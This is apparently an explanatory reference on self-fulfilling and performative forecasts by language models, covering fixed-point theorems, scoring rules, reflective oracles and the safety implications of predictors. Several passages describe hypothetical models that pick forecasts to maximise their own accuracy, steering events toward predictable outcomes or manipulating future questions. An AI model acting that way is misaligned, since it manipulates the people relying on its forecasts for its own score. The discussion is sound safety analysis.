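# Self-prediction and self-fulfilling forecasts in AI systems that predict text they influence

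## What does it mean to forecast text that the forecast influences?

A large language model predicts how a text continues, so people can use it to forecast documents that nobody has written yet. Suppose a newspaper asks a model to predict the report it will print about a bank next month. The model produces a story about customers queuing to withdraw their savings. The newspaper publishes the story on its website as a forecast, some depositors read it and move their money, and a month later a reporter writes about the queues. If the model had instead produced a routine story about quarterly earnings, the reporter might have had only earnings to write about. Either forecast would have helped cause the report that made it look accurate.

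Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" when a forecast changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a "performative utterance" is a sentence, such as "I promise", that performs an act when someone speaks it.

Depositors appear ready to react to text. The research company Say No to Disinfo and the communications firm Fenimore Harper showed 500 UK residents AI-generated stories about unsafe banks. Tech Monitor reports that 33.6 per cent said they were extremely likely to move their money and 27.2 per cent somewhat likely. These are stated intentions in response to disinformation, so they are weak evidence of how people would treat an honest forecast. But they are consistent with the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank, when depositors withdrew 42 billion dollars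 in 24 hours, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI generated content raises risks of more bank runs UK study shows* (2025).

### Language models as predictors of documents

In pretraining, the first phase of its training, a language model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model so that the token that actually followed gets a higher probability. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) compares this to predicting what a camera will show. The camera stands for the whole process that turns the world into training data, in which people write about events and a program collects and filters the pages. To predict this data well, a model needs some representation of the events behind the text, since what people write depends on what happens around them.

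On this view, a prompt is an observation. Conditioning on it means considering only the possible worlds in which that text exists and predicting what text comes with it. The inference runs backwards in time as well as forwards. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we conclude that it is buried there today. Small changes to a prompt can therefore greatly change the continuation. When Hubinger and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it continued with an essay explaining that no single solution exists. When the heading also attributed the text to a technical report from ARC, a research group, GPT-3.5 continued with a purported solution.

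A prompt can condition a model only on text that somebody could have written. A prompt that begins with the headline "Bank fails" selects the worlds in which that headline exists, including those where it appears in a hoax or a novel.

A related difficulty is that a model asked for next month's report may instead predict a text that exists today but carries a later date. Hubinger and colleagues found hints of this in one GPT-3.5 model, which often judged newspaper excerpts authentic when they had earlier dates but inauthentic when the same excerpts were dated after 2022. They held this conclusion only weakly, and the models are old. They thought training on time-ordered text, or on text with reliable date labels, would probably get a model to make real forecasts.

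A pretrained model is fairly close to a pure predictor. The assistants people use are less so, because developers train them further, often by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that raters prefer, and a preferred answer need not be a probable one. One can measure the difference through calibration. When a calibrated predictor gives events a 70 per cent chance, about 70 per cent of them happen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reprints OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers an explanation. Its theory derives calibration from the pretraining loss and gives no reason to expect it in a model tuned on preferences or rewards. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), such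 tuning can worsen calibration even while accuracy improves.

A second kind of evidence concerns how models treat their own text. During pretraining, a model's outputs never affect the text it reads next. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested whether later training makes a model treat its own text differently by measuring entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over the next token. For the assistant version of Llama-3.1-70B, median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat answers and 1.74 nats on ordinary web text. Much of that gap could come from the chat format, so they also had several models read each other's answers to the same 20 prompts. Every assistant model was most confident when reading its own answers. The pretrained version of Llama showed no such pattern. In another model family, OLMo-3, the effect appeared after supervised fine-tuning on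 example answers, before any reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning is not the only kind of training that moves a model away from passive prediction.

How much of the predictor survives later training is an open question. Hubinger and colleagues call it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning merely conditions the pretrained model, as a long prompt would. In support, they cite a mathematical result by Korbak and colleagues that if training penalises the model for drifting from its pretrained distribution, the optimum is that distribution after a Bayesian update on the reward. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, likewise treat later training as refining one character, "the Assistant", that a predictive model has learned to simulate. They are also unsure how complete their account is.

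The depositors withdraw their money whatever process wrote the article, but that process matters for guessing which article the model will write.

### How an output reaches the text it predicts

The most direct route runs through readers. They see the output, act on it, and change the events that the later document describes.

A forecast can also have influence through other AI systems. A trading program can read the forecast, copy it into its own, or anticipate it without seeing it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that, because of this last possibility, hiding a model's answer from every human reader does not fully remove its influence. The reaction depends on the kind of system involved. Mint's *Recall Black Monday?* describes a simulation by four economists at the European Central Bank, in which AI agents decided whether to pull out of a mutual fund. Agents that learned by trial and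 error tended to act alike, and they tended to withdraw en masse even when the fund's condition did not justify it. Agents built on language models formed different beliefs about what the others would do, which produced a messier pattern of partial withdrawals.

The remaining route is training data. The article stays on the web, a program collects it, and a later model learns from it. Text about AI systems can affect later AI systems in this way. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of malign AI behaviour to the pretraining data made the finished assistant behave worse, and adding benign descriptions made it behave better. The feedback is more direct in what *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) calls self-evolving systems, where updating a model also changes the data for its next update. Here the influence comes from all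 of the model's outputs together, so the performative prediction literature uses a "distribution map", which *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) defines as a function from a model's parameters to the data distribution that results from deploying the model.

### Terms

The *released forecast* is what readers or other systems see, as distinct from what the predictor computes internally. If a model gives a bank run a 10 per cent chance, and a newspaper prints a single article sampled from the model that describes a calm month, the released forecast is that article. A percentage that an assistant writes can also differ from its internal probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews work which found that assistants' written percentages were better calibrated than their internal probabilities, though still prone to overconfidence.

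The mathematics is simpler if the newspaper prints a number. Let $p$ be the printed probability of a run. The *response function* $f$ gives the true probability $f(p)$ that holds once $p$ is public. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, made up a response function for just this case:

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$$

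If the newspaper prints a forecast of 30 per cent, the chance of a run becomes 24.6 per cent, and if it prints 75 per cent, the chance becomes about 77 per cent.

A *fixed point*, or self-consistent forecast, is a forecast that is accurate after its release, so that $f(p) = p$, where $f(p)$ is the chance of the event once the forecast $p$ is published. In this example, 10, 60 and 90 per cent are all fixed points, because publishing any one of them makes it the actual chance.

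A forecast is *self-fulfilling* if releasing it makes the predicted event more likely than it would have been without the forecast, and *self-defeating* if releasing it makes the event less likely. If the bank would have had a 5 per cent chance of a run had the newspaper printed nothing, and a printed forecast of 30 per cent raises that chance to 24.6 per cent, the forecast is self-fulfilling but still wrong. (Oesterheld and colleagues use "self-fulfilling" differently, for fixed points.) A forecast of many Covid infections is self-defeating if it leads policy makers to impose distancing that reduces infections. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a stylised version in which every possible forecast would be wrong.

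Philosophers of science have argued over such definitions since the 1950s, mostly under the name of reflexive prediction. In Buck's standard example, an economist predicts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, growers believe him and plant something else, and the glut never comes. Harel (2026) reviews the debate in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*. Under the most popular definition, a prediction is reflexive if the way its author disseminated it helped cause it to come true or false. Kopec's weaker version requires only that dissemination change the probability of the event, which suits probabilistic forecasts better.

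Harel objects that the popular definition is too broad. He imagines a scholar who publishes a prediction of how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover the prediction because the scholar is well known, without reacting to what it claims or having any opinion on whether it is right, and their coverage brings the count up to the predicted number.

If depositors panic merely because the newspaper published a forecast about their bank, whatever the number, then the response function $f$ is flat at, say, 15 per cent for every $p$. Publication has done harm, but the forecaster can still be accurate by printing 15. Forecasting is harder when $f$ varies with $p$, because the content of the forecast then affects the outcome. Harel also requires that agents believe the prediction, and he allows that advanced AI systems could be such agents. For language models, I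 would keep his condition about content and drop the one about belief, because a program that copies an article into a training set has no beliefs about it, yet the content still shapes the next model.

Harel is also wary of comparisons with a world in which the forecast stayed private, because nobody can observe that world. The 5 per cent above depends on what would happen in such a world. He instead compares successive predictions of the same quantity, one made before the agents reacted and one made after.

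A *proper scoring rule* is a rule for scoring forecasts under which reporting one's true belief gives the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The logarithmic score is the one that matters most here. If the forecast gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$, and $i$ happens, the score is

$$S(p,i) = \log p_i,$$

and if the outcomes really follow a distribution $q$, the expected score is $\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. Take a forecaster who believes that a run has a 10 per cent chance. With natural logarithms, reporting 10 per cent gives an expected score of −0.325, reporting 5 per cent gives −0.346, and reporting 30 per cent gives −0.441. Honesty does best.

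Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in pretraining. The probability of a document is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before, so the token losses add up to minus the logarithmic score of the whole document. In pretraining, the forecast cannot influence the text, because the text already exists. When a forecast can influence its own outcome, the expected score becomes $\sum_i f_i(p) \log p_i$. The forecast $p$ then affects both the probability of each outcome and the score it receives, so honest forecasts are no longer guaranteed to maximise the expected score.

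### Why this bears on safety

People have proposed systems that only predict as a safer alternative to systems that pursue goals. The bank example shows a gap in that idea. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each prove accurate if printed, so requiring only accuracy doesn't determine which one the newspaper prints. The difference matters a great deal to the depositors, but whichever number is printed will lead to an outcome that nobody chose.

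A worse possibility, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that a model might choose its forecasts for their expected accuracy. It would then have an incentive to favour outcomes that are easy to predict, and highly predictable worlds are not generally good ones. They do not assume that models will do this, but they think it is plausible and would be dangerous. People also can't be relied on to avoid fulfilling a bad forecast. In their stock-market example, everyone would prefer the price to rise, but anyone who hears that it will fall is better off selling. Similarly, a depositor who hears that a bank run is coming is better off withdrawing their money. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that such systems place new responsibilities on developers, deployers and regulators, and that the ethical issues have received little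 attention.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes Scientist AI, a non-agentic predictor that estimates the probability of statements about the world and treats most documents as evidence that somebody claimed something. Its training is meant to be consequence-invariant, meaning that no signal favours a predictor for the effects of its released answers. A scaffold of ordinary program code around the predictor determines whether to release an answer or abstain, and it can first query the predictor about how much harm the release would do.

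## When is there a forecast that comes true once published, and when are there several?

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern claimed that economic theory and statistics alone could never make economic forecasting possible. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains his reason. A forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, which changes the outcome it was about. If the forecaster corrects for this reaction, people will react to the corrected forecast too, so it needs another correction, and so on without end.

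### The 1954 theorems

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon from the same year showed that a public forecast can be correct despite this regress. Grunberg and Modigliani compared a private prediction, which nobody else hears, with a public one, using the price of a commodity as their example. Suppliers act on the price they expect, so publishing a forecast $P$ changes the price to $R(P)$, where $R$ is the response function. According to Palacio-Vera's summary of the result in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (2023), a correct public forecast exists if $R$ is continuous and bounded. Simon applied the same idea to election forecasts, which can draw voters towards the leading candidate or the one who is behind.

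Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social prediction is making the private prediction. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), they replied to the philosopher Roger Buck that he had misunderstood their theorem. The theorem is about whether a correct number exists, not about a forecaster who reaches it after a series of failed forecasts. A forecaster who knew $R$ could publish that number the first time.

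Some philosophers rejected Simon's proof. One objection is that voters come in whole numbers, so a vote share can't vary continuously. This matters less for probabilities, since the chance of a bank run can vary smoothly even though a run either happens or doesn't. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* objects instead that the real burden of Simon's proof is "protosociological" and not mathematical. I think this is fair. The mathematics is sound, but it applies only if people respond continuously to the forecast, which mathematics can't establish.

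### Brouwer's theorem: at least one

Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. For a single probability, the theorem guarantees at least one fixed point if $f$ is continuous, meaning that $f(p)$ never jumps as $p$ changes.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain this case by drawing a square with the printed forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance of a run up the side. A forecast is accurate wherever the curve of $f$ meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve runs from the left edge to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal unless it leaves the square or has a break.

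Brouwer's theorem also covers forecasts with more than two outcomes. With three outcomes, such as a run, a government rescue and a calm month, each forecast is a point in a triangle. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) connects the theorem to a result about colourings called Sperner's lemma. We cut the triangle into many small triangles and colour each corner according to an outcome whose probability falls when the newspaper publishes that forecast. If no probability falls, the forecast is a fixed point. Otherwise, Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has corners of all three colours. Its corners are almost the same forecast, but publication lowers a different probability at each one. The three probabilities add up to 1, so they can't all fall together, and the changes near that triangle must be tiny. Repeating this with smaller and smaller triangles leads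 to a fixed point.

### Banach's theorem: exactly one

Brouwer's theorem allows any number of fixed points above zero. Stefan Banach's theorem guarantees exactly one, but it requires $f$ to damp differences between forecasts. There must be a number $L$ below 1 such that, for any two forecasts $p$ and $q$,

$$|f(p)-f(q)| \le L\,|p-q|.$$

$f$ cannot have two fixed points under this condition. Applying $f$ would leave both where they were, but $f$ has to bring them closer together.

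To see why there is a fixed point, take $f(p) = 0.05 + 0.5p$. Suppose the newspaper plans to print 30 per cent and works out that this would make the true chance 20 per cent. It changes its draft to 20, which would give 15, and then to 15, which would give 12.5. The corrections never end, but each is half the size of the one before, so the drafts converge on the fixed point, 10 per cent.

There can be several fixed points only if, somewhere, raising the forecast raises the chance of the event by at least as much. This is because $f$ rises as much as $p$ does between any two fixed points, so its average slope there is 1. If $f$ is continuous and falls as the forecast rises, there is exactly one fixed point, because a falling curve can cross the rising diagonal only once.

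Palacio-Vera finds a similar division in a model with two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, and "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a traffic jam. If a significant share of people are hermits, the model has a stable equilibrium, and a correct public forecast is possible if a correct private one is. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not.

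### The bank run with three accurate forecasts

The bank-run function of Oesterheld and colleagues, $f(p) = p - 1.5\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9)$, has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, because the product is zero only at those values. Any other forecast is too high if the product is positive and too low if it is negative.

| Printed forecast | Chance of a run after printing |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% |
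| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 75% | 77.2% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 95% | 92.8% |

Raising the forecast from 50 to 60 per cent raises the chance of a run by 12.4 percentage points. The slope of $f$ is above 1 for forecasts between 30 and about 77 per cent, so Banach's condition fails and $f$ can have more than one fixed point.

Continuous responses typically have an odd number of fixed points. Here $f(0)$ is 8.1 per cent and $f(1)$ is 94.6 per cent, so the curve starts above the diagonal and ends below it. Any continuous curve that does this has an odd number of fixed points, unless it touches the diagonal somewhere without crossing it. At the middle crossing, the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, so 60 per cent is a tipping point. If the newspaper prints 61, the chance of a run is 61.2 per cent, and if it prints 59, the chance is 58.8. Small departures from 60 grow,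 whereas departures from 10 or 90 shrink, and this affects which forecast repeated retraining settles on.

Which forecasts are accurate once published depends on how many people see and believe them. Suppose there is an even chance that the newspaper's website is down and nobody sees the forecast, and that the chance of a run is 5 per cent when nobody sees it. The response function becomes $0.025 + 0.5f(p)$. Its slope never exceeds 0.63, so there is only one fixed point, at about 7 per cent. The forecasts of 60 and 90 per cent are no longer accurate.

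Palacio-Vera points out that in the 1954 model, the correct forecast differs for every degree of belief among suppliers. To calculate it, the forecaster has to know how far suppliers will believe the forecast, along with every other equation in the model. Forecasters may therefore never find the correct forecast, even if one exists.

### A case with no accurate forecast

Now suppose that regulators step in whenever the printed forecast reaches 50 per cent. If they stay away, the chance of a run is 80 per cent, and if they step in, it is 20 per cent:

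$$f(p) = \begin{cases} 0.8 & \text{if } p < 0.5\\ 0.2 & \text{if } p \ge 0.5\end{cases}$$

No forecast is accurate once printed. A forecast below 50 per cent leads to a chance of 80 per cent, and a forecast of 50 per cent or more leads to a chance of 20 per cent. The smallest possible error is 30 points, which occurs when the newspaper prints exactly 50. Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply because $f$ is discontinuous at 50, where it jumps from above the diagonal to below it.

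A slightly less abrupt policy would restore a fixed point. Suppose the chance of a run falls steadily from 80 to 20 per cent as the forecast rises from 49 to 51 per cent. A forecast of 50 per cent would then be accurate, but if the newspaper printed 49.5, the chance of a run would be 65 per cent. The fixed point can therefore be of little practical use to a forecaster who is slightly wrong about how the regulators will respond.

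It is less clear how common such failures are. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, maintained that at least one correct prediction exists in most cases where public predictions defeat themselves. But Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it rests on a very narrow class of data. For AI forecasts, thresholds seem likely to cause such failures, since regulations and computer programs often contain rules such as "act if the number reaches 50 per cent".

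### When readers see a sampled article

The mathematics changes when the released forecast is a single sampled article and not a percentage. The derivation that follows is this reference's own.

Let $p_x$ be the probability that the model produces document $x$, and let $K(x,y)$ be the probability that the newspaper eventually prints document $y$ if it has published $x$ as the forecast. Readers react only to the document they see, so the overall probability of $y$ is

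$$f(p)_y = \sum_x p_x\,K(x,y).$$

This is linear in $p$, however complicated the readers' reactions are. It is also one step of a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on its current state. The states here are documents, and one step leads from the published forecast to the actual report. A fixed point is a distribution that this step leaves unchanged, called a stationary distribution. If there are finitely many possible documents, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one stationary distribution.

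For example, suppose there are only two possible articles, "run" and "calm". A run follows a published "run" article with probability 0.9 and a "calm" article with probability 0.2. If the model produces "run" with probability $r$, self-consistency requires

$$r = 0.9r + 0.2(1-r),$$

so $r = 2/3$. The model then produces "run" articles exactly as often as runs occur.

The regulators' example now also has a fixed point. Suppose the regulators respond to the article, so that a run happens with probability 0.2 after a "run" article and 0.8 after a "calm" article. Then $r = 0.2r + 0.8(1-r)$, which gives $r = 1/2$.

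But this kind of self-consistency may be of little use to readers, because it concerns the model's probabilities and readers see only one article. In the first example, the published article is right about 87 per cent of the time. In the regulators' example, the published article is wrong four times out of five, even though the model's probabilities are perfectly self-consistent.

A finite chain has several stationary distributions exactly when it contains two or more closed groups of documents with no document in common. A group is closed if publishing any document in it always leads to an actual report in the same group. If "run" articles always caused runs and "calm" articles always prevented them, each article would be a closed group, and every value of $r$ would be a fixed point. Any mixture of two stationary distributions is also stationary, so when readers see a single sampled document,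 there is either one fixed point or infinitely many, never exactly three as in the bank-run function.

Oesterheld and colleagues used the same linear form in simulations with five outcomes and remarked that the fixed point is unique except in degenerate cases. They chose this form for a toy model in which the forecast is a set of probabilities, whereas it follows from the setup when readers see one sampled document.

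Perfectly closed groups are unlikely, since a reporter can nearly always write something unexpected. Nearly closed groups are more plausible and almost as problematic. Suppose a run follows a "run" article with probability 0.999 and a "calm" article with probability 0.001. The only fixed point is 50 per cent, but every other value of $r$ is accurate to within 0.1 of a percentage point. If we reduce the second probability to 0.0001, the fixed point moves to about 9 per cent. The fixed point therefore depends on the probabilities of very rare events, which would be hard for a predictor to estimate.

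The result also depends on how the newspaper uses the model. If it always prints the article to which the model gives the higher probability, the response is no longer linear. In the first example, 90 and 20 per cent are then both fixed points. If the model gives a run a 90 per cent chance, the newspaper prints "run", which makes the chance 90 per cent, and if the model gives it 20 per cent, the newspaper prints "calm", which makes the chance 20 per cent. In the regulators' example, there is again no fixed point, unless the model gives the two articles equal probability and the newspaper tosses a coin.

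Publishing several samples can have a similar effect. Suppose the newspaper prints three separately sampled articles, and depositors follow the majority. A run has a 95 per cent chance if at least two articles predict one, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. The response function is $f(r) = 0.05 + 0.9(3r^2 - 2r^3)$, with fixed points at about 6, 50 and 94 per cent. With many samples, readers could estimate the model's probabilities from the share of articles that predict a run, so they would be reacting to something close to a printed percentage.

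### Programs that predict programs that contain them

The coin toss that resolves the regulators' example also appears in a theory of programs that predict each other. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) begins with a game called Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each could predict the other, the losing player would always be able to win by switching. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both loop forever.

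Fallenstein and colleagues give the programs access to an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program $M$, which returns 0 or 1, and a probability $p$. The oracle follows these rules:

- If $M$ returns 1 with probability greater than $p$, the oracle answers 1.
- If $M$ returns 1 with probability less than $p$, the oracle answers 0.
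- If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

They call an oracle that satisfies these rules for every question "reflective". It needs the random answers to handle programs such as one that asks the oracle whether the program itself will return 1 with probability above one half, and then returns the opposite of the answer. If the program returned 1 more than half the time, the oracle would always answer 1 and the program would always return 0, which is a contradiction. Returning 1 less than half the time leads to a similar contradiction. The program must therefore return 1 exactly half the time, with the oracle answering 0 and 1 equally often.

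The proof that reflective oracles exist uses Shizuo Kakutani's extension of Brouwer's theorem to functions that allow a range of values at some points. In the regulators' example, we could allow the chance of a run to be anything from 20 to 80 per cent when the forecast is exactly 50 per cent. This fills the gap in the curve, so the curve has to meet the diagonal. Fallenstein and colleagues do the same for all programs at once, using a table that lists the probability of each oracle answer and each program's output. A rule updates the oracle's entries from the programs' entries, and updates the programs' entries from the next step of each computation. When a program's probability is exactly at the threshold in the question, the rule allows any probability for the oracle's answer. A table that the rule can leave unchanged describes a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for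 Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) gives a simplified version of this proof.

The construction uses randomisation to guarantee a consistent set of predictions, but there can be many such sets, and randomisation doesn't determine which one comes true. Fallenstein and colleagues show that agents who use a reflective oracle to choose their best action will play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. They also show that every Nash equilibrium of such a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. For example, suppose two depositors each want to withdraw their money from a bank only if the other does. Under one oracle, each correctly predicts that the other will leave their money in the bank, while under another, each correctly predicts that the other will withdraw.

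Fallenstein and colleagues suggested using such an oracle to model a predictor that is part of the environment it predicts. They had in mind a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program as an explanation of the data, but left the details to later work.

### Why fixed points are hard to find

The existence theorems don't provide a fast way to find the forecast, but the search is easy for one probability and a known continuous $f$. The forecaster computes $f$ at 50 per cent. If the result is below 50, there is a fixed point in the lower half of the range, and if it is above 50, there is one in the upper half. Halving the range this way 20 times locates a fixed point to within one part in a million. For the bank-run function, this method finds the fixed point at 10 per cent but misses those at 60 and 90.

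The search can become much harder when there is more than one number to forecast. In the triangle from Sperner's lemma, we can find the three-coloured piece by following a path from one small triangle to the next. The path always ends, but it may pass through an enormous number of triangles first. Computer scientists group problems of this kind in a class called PPAD. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021) describes the problem that defines the class, in which we have one end of a path in a vast network and a way to look up any point's neighbours, and must find another end.

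*The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (2020) explains that finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is PPAD-complete, even for functions of two numbers. A fast general method would therefore also solve every other problem in PPAD quickly, including computing Nash equilibria in two-player games. Nobody knows of such a method. *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2007) shows that the difficulty is essentially the same whether the search space has two long dimensions or many short ones.

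These results concern the worst case at high precision. A newspaper forecasting two probabilities to the nearest per cent has only 10,201 combinations to check. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{470}$ possible documents of 100 tokens. The equations for a stationary distribution over these documents are linear, but there are too many to write down.

*Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) distinguishes two kinds of approximate answer, a point that $f$ barely moves and a point close to a true fixed point. In the nearly closed chain with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, $f$ moves a forecast of 90 per cent by less than 0.1 of a percentage point, but the fixed point is 40 points away. If $f$ strongly shrinks the differences between forecasts, a forecast that it barely moves is guaranteed to be near the true fixed point. A nearly accurate forecast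 may be good enough for readers, but if many forecasts are nearly accurate, we learn little about which one a predictor will give.

Forecasters can avoid some of this difficulty by accepting a weaker standard, calibration on average. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how to find randomised forecasts that meet this standard even when the response function jumps. The forecaster publishes a number in each of many rounds, observes what happens, and adjusts its forecasting rule with a standard learning algorithm. Afterwards it picks one of its past rules at random for each new forecast. The resulting forecasts pass a chosen set of statistical tests, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. The tests must treat nearly equal forecasts in nearly the same way.

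The regulators' example shows why that condition matters. Suppose the newspaper prints 49 per cent half the time and 51 per cent the other half, and runs follow the first forecast 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The forecast and the frequency of runs both average 50 per cent, so a test that barely distinguishes 49 from 51 detects almost no error, although each forecast is off by 31 points when checked separately.

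Perdomo also warns that calibrated forecasts can be uninformative. He constructs a case in which the forecasts pass every test of this kind but explain none of the variation in outcomes, even though other forecasts would have caused more predictable outcomes.

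## Would a model trained on past text reason about its own influence?

In the bank example, the newspaper's model would look for one of the three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, only if it accounted for the effect of printing its forecast. Otherwise it would predict the chance of a run when nobody sees a forecast, which is 5 per cent. Printing that figure would raise the true chance to 8.5 per cent.

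Pretraining doesn't determine whether a model will account for its own influence. Since the model's forecasts never changed the text it trained on, Hubinger and colleagues conclude that training gives it no incentive to do so. But training gives it no incentive to ignore its influence either, because the data contain no case where a forecast would have been expected to change the outcome but didn't. A model that predicts what will happen and a model that predicts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast would make identical forecasts about past articles and receive identical losses. Their forecasts would differ only once the newspaper started publishing them.

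Rubi and Johannes make the same argument at greater length in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*. Both also worked on the paper by Hubinger and colleagues, so the two papers are not independent sources for it. "Underspecification" means that several rules fit the training data equally well but disagree about new cases.

A model could learn to reason about influence from its training text, since people often discuss how forecasts will affect events. The text may also describe the effects of a close predecessor. For example, if the newspaper published forecasts from last year's version of its model, this year's version may train on articles about how depositors reacted.

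### How a model might handle its own forecast

The simplest possibility is that the model leaves its forecast out of its picture of the world and reports 5 per cent.

A model could also follow the effects of its forecast for a limited number of steps. It would start with a rough guess at what the newspaper will print, work out how depositors would react, and use the result as its next guess. Hubinger and colleagues don't think this is necessarily dangerous, but they worry that nobody knows where the first guess would come from. The first guess can greatly affect the result. In the bank example, a model that starts from 5 per cent moves to 8.5 and then 9.4, approaching 10, while one that starts from 70 per cent moves to 71.8 and then 73.8, approaching 90. If regulators step in whenever the forecast reaches 50 per cent, the guesses alternate between 80 and 20, so the answer depends on when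 the model stops.

*Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness* describes how a model could make a self-fulfilling prediction by accident. Suppose the model simulates a version of itself with less computing power, which simulates a still weaker version, and so on. Eventually one version runs out of computing power and gives no answer. The version above it predicts a world without that answer, the next predicts how the world reacts to that prediction, and each further version takes another step towards a fixed point.

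A cruder approach is to rely on a generalisation, such as "the newspaper's forecasts usually come true". The same post explains how this can also lead to a fixed point. The model drafts an account of the next month in which the newspaper prints 30 per cent, and calculates that the chance of a run would then be 24.6 per cent. This conflicts with the generalisation, so the model changes the printed forecast to 24.6 per cent, which changes the chance again. It repeats this until the two numbers agree. The model can do this without identifying the forecast as its own, because the method only requires it to treat some forecaster as reliable and revise its account until it is consistent.

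The post's author later conceded that this might not happen, because a revision that removes one inconsistency can create another. But accounts in which the forecast comes true would still be among the most plausible, so a good search would tend to find them. Beam search, which generates text by keeping many partial continuations and discarding the improbable ones, could find them. If the model assigns a low probability to a false forecast, beam search discards the continuations in which the newspaper's forecast fails.

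Finally, a model might deliberately solve for a fixed point, but its training data wouldn't determine which one it chooses if there are several. Rubi and Johannes compare a model that reports its honest estimate with one that reports whatever earns the best expected score. Under a proper scoring rule, the two give the same forecasts on past data. If forecasts of 80 and 30 per cent would each be accurate once made, the score-maximiser picks 80 because the outcome is then less uncertain, whereas the honest model has no reason to prefer either. They think honest reporting is somewhat more likely to emerge, because both models have to estimate the probabilities but the score-maximiser also has to do a further calculation that never improved its score in training.

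Past data also can't show whether a model maximises the accuracy of each forecast separately or its accuracy over all the forecasts it will ever make. A model that does the latter might give a poor forecast today if this leads people to ask it easier questions tomorrow. Rubi and Johannes find it plausible that models will treat each forecast separately by default, but they know of no way to guarantee it. They think a model is unlikely to ignore every kind of influence its forecasts could have by default.

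### The Predict-O-Matic and its self-model

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a 2019 story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, is about a start-up building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer if everyone uses it. Several different answers might come true if the machine gave them, so it has to choose among them. The inventor suggests that it could choose at random, which alarms the intern because companies and nations may depend on the choice.

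An engineer in the story adds that the machine doesn't distinguish its answer from the observation it expects. The probability of an observation, given that the machine predicts it, is then the probability of an event given itself, which is always 1.

John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, disputed this. The machine doesn't know its prediction until it has finished working it out, so it can't treat the prediction as given. He expected such a machine to be a "dualist", meaning that it might know of a device called the Predict-O-Matic but would model it like any other object. He contrasted it with a famous stock analyst who thinks a share is overvalued but realises, before publishing, that his column would make investors sell until the share was no longer overvalued. The analyst therefore looks for a column that will still be true after people read it. A system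 that only maps data to predictions doesn't perform this extra check unless something adds it.

Demski replied that a machine can often guess its answer before finishing the computation. He also doubted that searching for a fixed point is sharply distinct from drifting into one. Suppose somebody often asks the machine what they will do next, and tends to follow the prediction. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the regularities, and its predictions become still easier to follow. Together, the person and the machine reach a fixed point without either searching for one. If the machine learns to anticipate this process, it will predict the fixed point directly.

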